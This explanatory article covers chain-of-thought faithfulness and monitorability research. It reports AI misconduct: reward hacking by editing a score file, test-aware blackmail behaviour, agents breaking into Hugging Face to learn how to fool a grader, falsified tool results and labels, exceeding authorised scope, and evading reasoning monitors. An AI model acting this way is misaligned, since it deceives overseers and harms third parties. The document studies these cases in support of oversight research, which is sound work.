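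The less often a model mentions the influences on its answers, the less a reader can learn from reasoning that doesn't mention one. Suppose the user's opinion decides 20 of 100 answers, and the model never mentions that opinion when it had no effect. If the model mentions the opinion in 25% of the cases where it matters, it does so 5 times. The opinion still decided 15 of the other 95 answers, or about 16%. That is only slightly below the 20% chance the user would have assumed before reading the reasoning. If the model mentions the opinion in 88% of the cases where it matters, the chance falls to about 3%.

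Users rarely know which rate applies to their question. They can run a rough hint test by asking again in a new conversation without giving their opinion. Because answers also change by chance, they would need to ask several times with and without it before concluding much from a difference.

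## Evidence from changing the reasoning and looking inside the model

A hint test relies on what the model writes about itself. Two other kinds of experiment work even if the model doesn't report what influenced its answer. Researchers can change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or measure activity inside the network and compare it with the written reasoning.

Outsiders don't have the access needed to study Claude, GPT or Gemini this way, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models or from Anthropic's studies of its own models.

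### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced several of the standard experiments. They prompted a chat model with 175 billion parameters to think step by step about multiple-choice questions, then interfered with its reasoning in four ways:

- They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer.
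- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with dots.
- They had a language model reword it.

In one question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the share of the whole population with at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly got 7.2%. In the corrupted version, the second figure in the reasoning was 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still contained the correct figure, so the model was evidently working from the corrupted reasoning.

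How much the reasoning mattered depended on the task. On algebra word problems, having the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, so it had little need for reasoning there.

Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy, which suggests that extra processing time alone doesn't explain why reasoning helps. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing.

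The effect of reasoning also depended on model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. A more capable model can answer more questions without working through them, so its written reasoning has less effect on its answers.

These models wrote about four sentences per question, far less than current reasoning models do. Lanham and colleagues note that they had no independent way to know the model's real reasoning process. If changing the text changes the answer, the model is using the text, but something else may also have shaped the answer. The text could still be accurate even if the answer stays the same, because a model might split 18 × 25 into two products internally, then write down the same split without needing the written version.

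### Letting the model choose a different sentence

An inserted mistake can clash with the surrounding sentences, so the model may react to the oddness rather than the content. *LIFT* (2025) uses truncation as a separate check for this reason. But truncation removes every later step along with the one researchers want to test, and it can also miss the effect of a sentence that matters only later in the reasoning.

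Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided both problems by letting the model finish. They took 20 chains of reasoning that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 had produced on hard mathematics problems. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from the point just before it. In the second set, they kept only the runs where the model replaced the sentence with one that meant something different. They then compared the final answers from the two sets.

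The measure they used, KL divergence, is zero when both sets of runs give the same mix of answers and rises as the mixes move apart:

importance = sum over all answers of p × ln(p ÷ q)

p is the share of runs that give a particular answer without the sentence, and q is the share with it. In an invented example, the model answers 19 in 30% of runs without the sentence and 20 in the other 70%. With the sentence, it answers 19 in 90% of runs and 20 in 10%. The sentence's importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.03.

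In one of the real problems, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model at first headed toward an answer of 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the right answer is 19. In its 13th sentence, the model began to convert the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching 19 rose sharply. If researchers had stopped it there and demanded an answer, they would have missed the importance of that sentence, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

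Across the 20 chains, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt tended to matter more than calculations or recalled facts. For example, once a model has decided to convert a number to decimal, the arithmetic that follows is largely settled. A thinking summary that kept the arithmetic but left out the change of plan would therefore omit the sentence that led the model to the correct answer.

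To check the resampling results, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model from using one earlier sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 chains, but weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20. The sample is small, and resampling can underestimate a sentence's importance if the model can reach the same answer in several ways.

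Some words affect a model's reasoning without explaining its answer. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) forced the reasoning on school mathematics problems to start with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Reasoning that started with "Okay" or "Alright" ran longer.

### How far into the text changes still matter

Most steps in a chain of reasoning might affect the answer, but the last ones might not. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) looked for a point where steps stop affecting the answer in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers altered one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and deleted everything after it. Then they measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell.

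They define that preference as the margin between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one:

loss = (margin with sound reasoning − margin with altered reasoning) ÷ size of the margin with sound reasoning × 100

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. A negative loss means the model favoured the right answer more strongly after researchers damaged its reasoning.

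On school arithmetic, the average loss was over 96% for a Llama model and a DeepSeek coding model, and 61% for a Gemma model. On logic puzzles about made-up creatures, Gemma got 99% of the answers right, but its average loss was −52%. Gemma evidently didn't need the steps it had written for those puzzles, and they may even have hindered it.

Ye and colleagues report a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through the chain, after which further steps have little effect or a negative one. Their detailed results vary more widely. In arithmetic, the horizon comes at step 5 or 6 of 8. In the logic puzzles, it comes at step 11 of 16 for Gemma but at the last step for the other two models, so they have no further steps.

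The horizon is defined as the step where an alteration does the most damage on average. Some step will always have the highest average, even if nothing changes there. None of the three models was a reasoning model, and each task had only 100 examples. The 70–85% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much of Claude's or GPT's thinking matters.

### What a probe can find

A network represents text as lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as which of four options the model will choose. They record the activations and final answers for many questions, train the probe on these pairs, and test it on new questions.

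If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Ye and colleagues give an example in which Gemma had to name the next closing bracket in a nested string. A probe correctly identified the number of open brackets 82% of the time, yet Gemma got none of the answers right. They conclude that Gemma had the relevant structure but failed to use it. That conclusion goes a little too far, because knowing that three brackets are open doesn't tell you whether the next one to close is round or square.

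Probes are more informative in combination with interventions. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when R1 and gpt-oss-120b settle on an answer. At each point in the reasoning, they made three predictions of the model's final choice:

- A probe predicted it from the activations.
- The model itself had to stop and answer at once.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and named the option that the model had settled on, if any.

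When the probe and the forced answer are right long before Gemini can identify the answer from the model's reasoning text, the model already has something close to a final answer that the text doesn't yet show.

This happened often on MMLU, whose exam questions mostly test recall. The probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, and Gemini reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

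Boppana and colleagues summarise the difference by comparing how fast the probe and Gemini improve. A value near zero means that they improve at about the same pace, so the text keeps up with the activations:

| Model | MMLU (easier) | GPQA-Diamond (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

For R1, the mismatch almost disappears on hard questions. For gpt-oss-120b, it only halves, so difficulty doesn't guarantee that the text will keep up.

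Two of R1's responses show the contrast. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was already over 90% at the end of the question, and it didn't change. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first predicted an answer that would be correct for Python 2. At step 38, R1 noted the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched.

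A perfect summary of the "New World Order" response would describe a careful comparison of four options, making the question seem more open than it was.

Boppana and colleagues call this kind of text "performative", which suggests a show for an audience. It could also be a form of checking, since people who are sure of an answer sometimes go through the alternatives too. The paper attributes the text to training that rewards R1 and similar models mainly for right answers, which gives them little incentive to be brief or to say early on that they are confident.

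Much of the later text made little difference to accuracy on the easier questions. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens.

In a family of models based on R1, the probe could usually identify the final MMLU answer earlier in the largest model than in the smallest. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models tend to rely less on their written reasoning on the same task.

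Expressions of doubt in the reasoning, such as "wait", seem to be some evidence of real uncertainty. According to the paper's abstract, moments such as backtracking occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but the figures inside the paper are weaker. In R1's MMLU responses, such moments made up 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. They also didn't reliably come just before or after a shift in the prediction, so a reader can't assume that the model switched answers at a "wait".

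### Tracing a calculation through the network

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. With circuit tracing, researchers try to map the steps of a computation without knowing them in advance. They break the network's activity into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. They trace which features strengthen or weaken others as the model processes a particular prompt. Then they suppress or swap some features and check whether the output changes as the map predicts.

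Anthropic used this method in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 through parallel paths. Claude afterwards described the schoolbook method instead. Another case in the same work is closer to extended thinking, because Claude wrote its steps before the answer. The problem involved the cosine of a large number, which Claude couldn't easily calculate. When the user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to it.

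Suppose the last step is to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggests that the result is 4. The model can write that the cosine is 0.8, multiply by 5 and confirm the user's answer. The multiplication is correct, and nothing in the text shows that the model got 0.8 by working backward from 4.

Changing the text wouldn't expose this. If researchers replaced 0.8 with 0.6, the model would probably answer 3. That would show that the answer depended on the number written in the last step, but not where the 0.8 came from. To find that out, researchers have to look at what happened in the network before the model wrote the number.

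Claude sometimes did carry out the steps it wrote down. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the square root of 64, an intermediate step that Claude had written down.

Circuit tracing takes a lot of work, and Anthropic said the method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. Boppana and colleagues add that such tools scale poorly to very long texts, and a single chain of reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. The cosine case shows that a model can work backwards from a suggested answer, but not how often models do so.

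### Concepts that the model never writes down

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a way to find concepts that a model could put into words but hasn't. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens identifies the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later in the text.

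To find these patterns, the researchers measured how small changes in activity at one layer affect the last layer, and averaged the effect over 1,000 sample texts. The averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from the way the model happens to use it in one passage. The lens then gives each word a score:

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

In this formula, h is the activity at the chosen layer and J is its average effect on the last layer. W turns last-layer activity into a score for each word, "norm" rescales the activity, and "softmax" converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words give researchers a rough description of what is active at that point.

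Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the results for a general audience. In one test, Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. It did not write "spider", but the lens showed that "spider" was active partway through the network.

As with a probe, that finding alone doesn't prove that Claude used the concept, so the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", and Claude answered 6. They also swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to match.

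Claude could also calculate silently. The researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. It wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

These patterns account for less than a tenth of the activity in the network, but some tasks depend on them. When the researchers removed the most active ones throughout a text, Claude's performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero, but Claude could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

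Most of the network's processing doesn't go through these patterns. In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked to name the language, Claude said French, and asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude named Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Claude used different information to name the language than to write in it.

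Written reasoning can therefore leave out both concepts that the model could have named, such as "spider", and processing that it has trouble reporting. A model that learned to be more forthcoming might mention the spider, but it would probably still struggle to describe how it keeps a sentence grammatical, and any account it gave might be a guess.

The omissions can matter for safety. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. While the model typed the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation". In a staged scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Claude had written anything. Without intervention, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in this scenario, but it sometimes did after the researchers suppressed the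 activity patterns for such words. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test, although suppressing activity in a network can also have side effects.

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it covers only single-token concepts, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. The readings also need interpreting, since a word such as "manipulation" could reflect a plan to deceive, recognition that the edit is wrong, or just the topic. Anthropic has released the code for the lens, and *J-Space*, an outside walk-through of the method on the Hugging Face site, includes a small reproduction on an open model.

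The spider and France examples also need only a step or two of reasoning. For a long series of dependent steps, a model still has to write something down. The experiments show that models can do part of their reasoning without writing it down, but don't measure how much models leave unwritten during extended thinking.

### Does a chain of thought explain the answer?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning can mislead and is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". That is, people could learn how a model reached its answer without the written reasoning, for instance by tracing the computation directly, and reading a plausible chain of reasoning doesn't guarantee that they understand how the model reached its answer.

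The cosine example supports the claim that the text isn't sufficient. Claude's steps led neatly to an answer that had also determined what those steps were. The logic puzzles given to Gemma support the claim too, because Gemma favoured its answers more strongly when researchers damaged the steps before them. There is less evidence that people can do without the text. The methods for looking inside a model are slow or partial, and nobody has used them to fully explain a long chain of reasoning.

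In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava defend the reasoning text, arguing that an account that leaves something out is incomplete but not necessarily false. They directly challenge the practice of calling reasoning unfaithful because it doesn't mention a planted hint, but such omissions are only part of what Barez and colleagues object to.

In one test, they took responses that had followed a hint without mentioning it, replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, they counted the reasoning as faithful. Many of the chains of thought that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models.

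This is good evidence that the text affected the answer, but weaker evidence that the text was faithful, because a model can depend on a false account of its own reasoning. For example, deleting Claude's steps in the cosine problem might change the answer, even though those steps hide where the 0.8 came from.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a different defence of the reasoning text, arguing that when a model thinks out loud, more of the relevant computation takes place in ordinary language. On a long problem, the text is then part of the working, and a reader can follow that part directly. R1's results on GPQA-Diamond fit this view, as does the base-16 problem, where one written change of plan led to the right answer. The paper also warns that when an ordinary chat model is prompted to reason, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest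 of its output.

The defence best supports the claim that reasoning on hard problems is worth reading. It doesn't address Barez and colleagues' point about relying on the text as an explanation, because even text that a model actually used can leave out where the reasoning started. A doctor might ask a model to choose a treatment and mention that she is leaning towards a particular drug. The model could then work through the symptoms, doses and side effects in text it needs to reach its answer, without writing that it began with the drug she named.

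## What developers and evaluators learned by reading raw reasoning

Developers can read the raw reasoning they withhold from users, and they sometimes let outside evaluators read it too. Their reports come from long, realistic tasks, which differ greatly from multiple-choice questions with a planted hint.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI at first reported that the agents did this to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research scientist then spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions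 and raw reasoning, and conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked.

The ExploitGym benchmark gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to obtain a piece of data called a flag. This is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without using the flaws.

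The agents' reasoning explains why they didn't stop there, which would be hard to see from their actions alone. They had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. About 700 of them joined an attack on another company, largely in the hope of learning how to fool this check. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have simply submitted the flags.

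The agents' messages about the scorer were also evidence of what they believed. But Greenblatt wrote on X that not having the raw reasoning would have greatly hindered the investigation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the investigators had a model list every reason it could find in each transcript:

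| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons, so the table can't show which one mattered most. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they had no time to check the classifications carefully. OpenAI's first explanation therefore had some basis but was incomplete.

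The reasoning also showed that many agents knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. From the actions alone, the investigators could not have told whether the agents knew this or had misunderstood their instructions. In all the transcripts, they found only three to six cases of an agent considering telling a human about the misconduct, and none of those agents tried.

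### Raw reasoning read through another model

The investigators had the raw reasoning but could read only a little of it themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it, and it wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators therefore often relied on a model's account of the reasoning, much as users rely on a thinking summary.

That account was sometimes misleading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, but GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the model suggested that its first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

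Even in the raw reasoning, some passages were so terse that the investigators had to guess at their meaning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI let them publish only thirty raw snippets, so the public report paraphrases many others.

The transcripts were also incomplete, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and at least 96 of them contained tool results that agents had falsified. The falsifications found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could have missed subtler ones.

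They also found very little reasoning about hiding from people, though an agent can act on a simple intention without writing it down.

They also could not test whether the motives the agents wrote down had caused the attack. One test would be to rerun the same agents, tell them that nobody checks the transcripts, and see whether they still attack Hugging Face. But OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

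### Counting statements of being tested

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. Evaluators count these statements because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a nearly finished version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Judged only by those results, Astra would seem far more honest than Sol.

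Astra had low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests, but its reasoning made that result much less reassuring. In 41.1% of Apollo's samples at the "xhigh" effort setting, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At "max", Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, partly because it had so little time for testing.

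These percentages are based on what Astra wrote, which may differ from what it recognised, as Anthropic's blackmail test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. Longer reasoning also gives a model more opportunities to mention a test, which could explain some of the rise at "max".

A model's statement that it is being tested doesn't show that the thought affected its behaviour. OpenAI calls any reasoning about how a model will be graded, rewarded or monitored "metagaming". It reserves "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the test's result.

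The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into the same difficulty when it gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to provoke such attacks, Astra always considered in its reasoning what the assignment allowed, but still often went beyond it.

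Astra also often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes pointed to real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence of danger in the real world. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their instructions. A remark such as "this is probably a test" therefore doesn't prove that a model would hold back in a real environment. AISI was still investigating how much these beliefs influenced Astra.

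### How OpenAI measures monitorability

To measure how often a monitor notices misbehaviour, researchers need many cases in which they already know what the model did. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of such cases in December 2025 in *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI says the set has 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In each, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did.

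The evaluations are of three types:

- **Intervention:** Researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
- **Process:** The task has few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome property:** Researchers can measure something about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

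OpenAI runs the monitor with only the reasoning, with only the actions and final output, and with both. It scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is the same as their product:

g-mean² = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 cheating runs and clears 90 of 100 honest ones. Its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every cheating run but clears no honest ones, so it scores zero. Flagging runs by coin flip would score about 0.25.

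Monitors that can read a model's reasoning do substantially better than those that see only its actions. Longer reasoning generally makes a model easier to monitor, but it also costs more. Inc. Russia reports that in earlier OpenAI research, a relatively small model that reasoned at length sometimes matched a stronger model that reasoned briefly. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power.

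Chance complicates intervention tests as well as ordinary hint tests, so *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) warns that a higher detection rate may not mean a monitor has become better at spotting a hint's influence. For example, if a model gave the hinted answer in 40 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it, the hint would explain only about 20 of the 60. A test that expected the monitor to flag all 60 would mark it wrong for correctly clearing the other 40. OpenAI filters its data to reduce this noise and doesn't report an intervention result if fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect.

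*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) examines only whether a given influence was among the key factors behind a model's answer, and whether a monitor could tell. The paper claims to be the first to show monitoring failures in cases where the model needed its written reasoning. If the finding holds, that reasoning may not reveal the key factors even when the model couldn't have solved the problem without it.

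### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". But in September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than previous models.

Most of the decrease came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same effort setting and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap narrowed for longer texts and largely closed in several environments.

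In two environments it did not. In one, which used health questions, the patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Longer reasoning didn't solve this.

Astra's final answers to these questions, however, acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A reader of Astra's health advice might therefore learn more about that opinion's influence from the answer than from the reasoning. In Young's experiment with open-weight models, by contrast, the reasoning usually contained admissions that the answer left out.

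Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the reason was not always reassuring. In one environment, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitors did better with Astra because it hid the leak less skilfully. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse with Astra.

OpenAI was still looking for the cause. It tested Astra with reasoning switched off, a setting it doesn't offer customers, and found that Astra could do far more without it than earlier models could. AISI's results suggested that the tasks Astra can handle without written reasoning may have grown about ten times longer, and a model with this ability depends less on writing its plans down.

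Astra could also control the content of its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and this ability grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI had previously admitted that graders could see the reasoning during some of its training. It was "fairly confident" that grading had put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning.

Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass the text through the same layers several times before producing a token (Fortune, 2026). This lets a model carry out more steps in a row without writing anything. Some outside experts were concerned about this design, though they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further.

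OpenAI was quite confident that changes in architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, as described by Inc. Russia, links less transparent reasoning to architecture, training methods, greater ability and the wish to save computing power. Both can be true, because a model may write less without being better at controlling what it writes. In some of that study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at escaping detection.

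The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. He expects such monitoring to have little value soon where it matters most. This prediction goes further than the results he quotes, and he accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

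### Why evaluators ask for the original text

A model's actions often don't show why it took them. In the system card, OpenAI gives the example of a model that performs badly at AI safety research. The model may lack the ability or may be underperforming on purpose, and its work could look the same either way. The raw reasoning might show which explanation is right, but a summary could easily omit the one sentence that reveals it.

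METR wants companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. It would like independent researchers to carry out these investigations, or at least review them.

So far, developers have decided how much outsiders can read. Apollo tested Astra for three days and could see its reasoning on two of them. It could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's statements about being tested with those of GPT-5.5. Apollo's results don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels so much more often because it was less likely to notice the test.

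METR and Redwood received more. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations of this sample, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set. With the larger set, they could study how agents came to join the attack, including agents that had first spent days on other projects.

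OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

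### Why known cases cannot give a rate

Developers find misbehaviour more easily when the model's reasoning reveals it. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 runs, and their reasoning reveals it in 40. If the developer discovers 38 of those 40 runs but only 2 of the other 60, the reasoning reveals the misbehaviour in 95% of the known cases (38 of 40), although the true rate is 40%.

The attack on Hugging Face is partly an exception, because the company had shut the agents out before the investigators read any of their reasoning. But the list of motives still depends on what the agents wrote, so it would have missed any reason an agent never put into words.

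OpenAI's monitorability tests avoid this problem because researchers choose the tasks in advance and count the silent runs too. But a model may write differently in a test than in real use. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write much less.

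## How visible thinking affects the people who read it

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days and a second model to help them read reasoning, while an ordinary user may glance for a few seconds at the thinking panel above an answer. Experiments suggest that thinking text can change how people judge a chatbot and its answers, even when the text is unrelated to how the model produced those answers.

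### What the interface suggests

The design of a thinking display creates expectations before anyone reads the reasoning itself:

| What the reader sees | What it suggests | How accurate that is |
|---|---|---|
| The label "Thinking" | The model deliberates as a person would | The model does write text that its later words depend on, but researchers dispute the comparison with human thought |
| "I" and "let me" | The model is describing its own work | In Claude and ChatGPT, a summarizer wrote the visible text |
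| A timer, such as "Thought for 12 seconds" | A longer wait means more careful work | The wait also depends on the speed of the servers |
| A panel that opens with a click | The full record is inside | For most hosted models, the panel holds at most a summary |
| Text that appears word by word | The reader is watching the model think | A summary can stream while the model is still reasoning, but an app can also animate finished text |

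In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) displayed edited reasoning at 20 words per second to create a sense of deliberation. A comparison group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking".

Users can also take a pause as a sign of effort. In Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues' *Watching AI Think* (2026), a thinking panel stayed on screen for five seconds, whatever the user had written. One participant said the chatbot "was really processing before responding", and that this inspired confidence.

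### Thinking text written for effect

Cox and colleagues asked 234 people in the United States to tell a chatbot about two personal problems: a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had stirred up difficult feelings. One group saw no thinking text, a second saw thinking text that emphasised emotional support, and a third saw thinking text that emphasised expertise.

The researchers had GPT-4o write this text as one or two sentences about the chatbot's values and intentions, and told it not to describe the reply, so none of it was real reasoning. They generated the advice with the same prompt in all three groups. The experiment therefore measures the effect of displaying such text and can't show how people respond to a model's actual reasoning.

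Compared with no thinking, the emotional text raised ratings of the chatbot's emotional responsiveness from 35 to 49 out of 100, and of its overall empathy from 46 to 56. Ratings of its warmth rose from 4.0 to 4.7 out of 7. The expert text raised ratings of understanding and trust from 62 to 72 out of 100. The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, but its means and standard deviations imply moderate effects of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Ratings of competence and respect did not differ significantly between the groups, nor did people's desire to use the chatbot again.

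The group that saw no thinking also didn't wait through the five-second panel, so the pause may explain part of these differences. The pause can't explain why the emotional text scored ten points higher than the expert text on emotional responsiveness, since both groups had it. That difference was only just statistically significant.

The display could also backfire. Some participants found the emotional text fake or patronising. Others expected a more personal reply than they got, and one complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Still, the average ratings suggest that a company could make a chatbot seem more caring or trustworthy without improving its advice.

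### Errors that readers miss

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice flaws in reasoning. Each of the 800 participants saw an image with a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning for that verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In other versions, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail.

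| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Trust fell when the reasoning was flawed, so participants paid some attention to its quality. But those who missed an error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the rating for sound reasoning.

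The low figure for missing steps is a particular concern for thinking summaries, since a reader who easily spots a contradiction may not notice that a summary has left out the step that mattered. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may also have considered a missing step too obvious to need stating.

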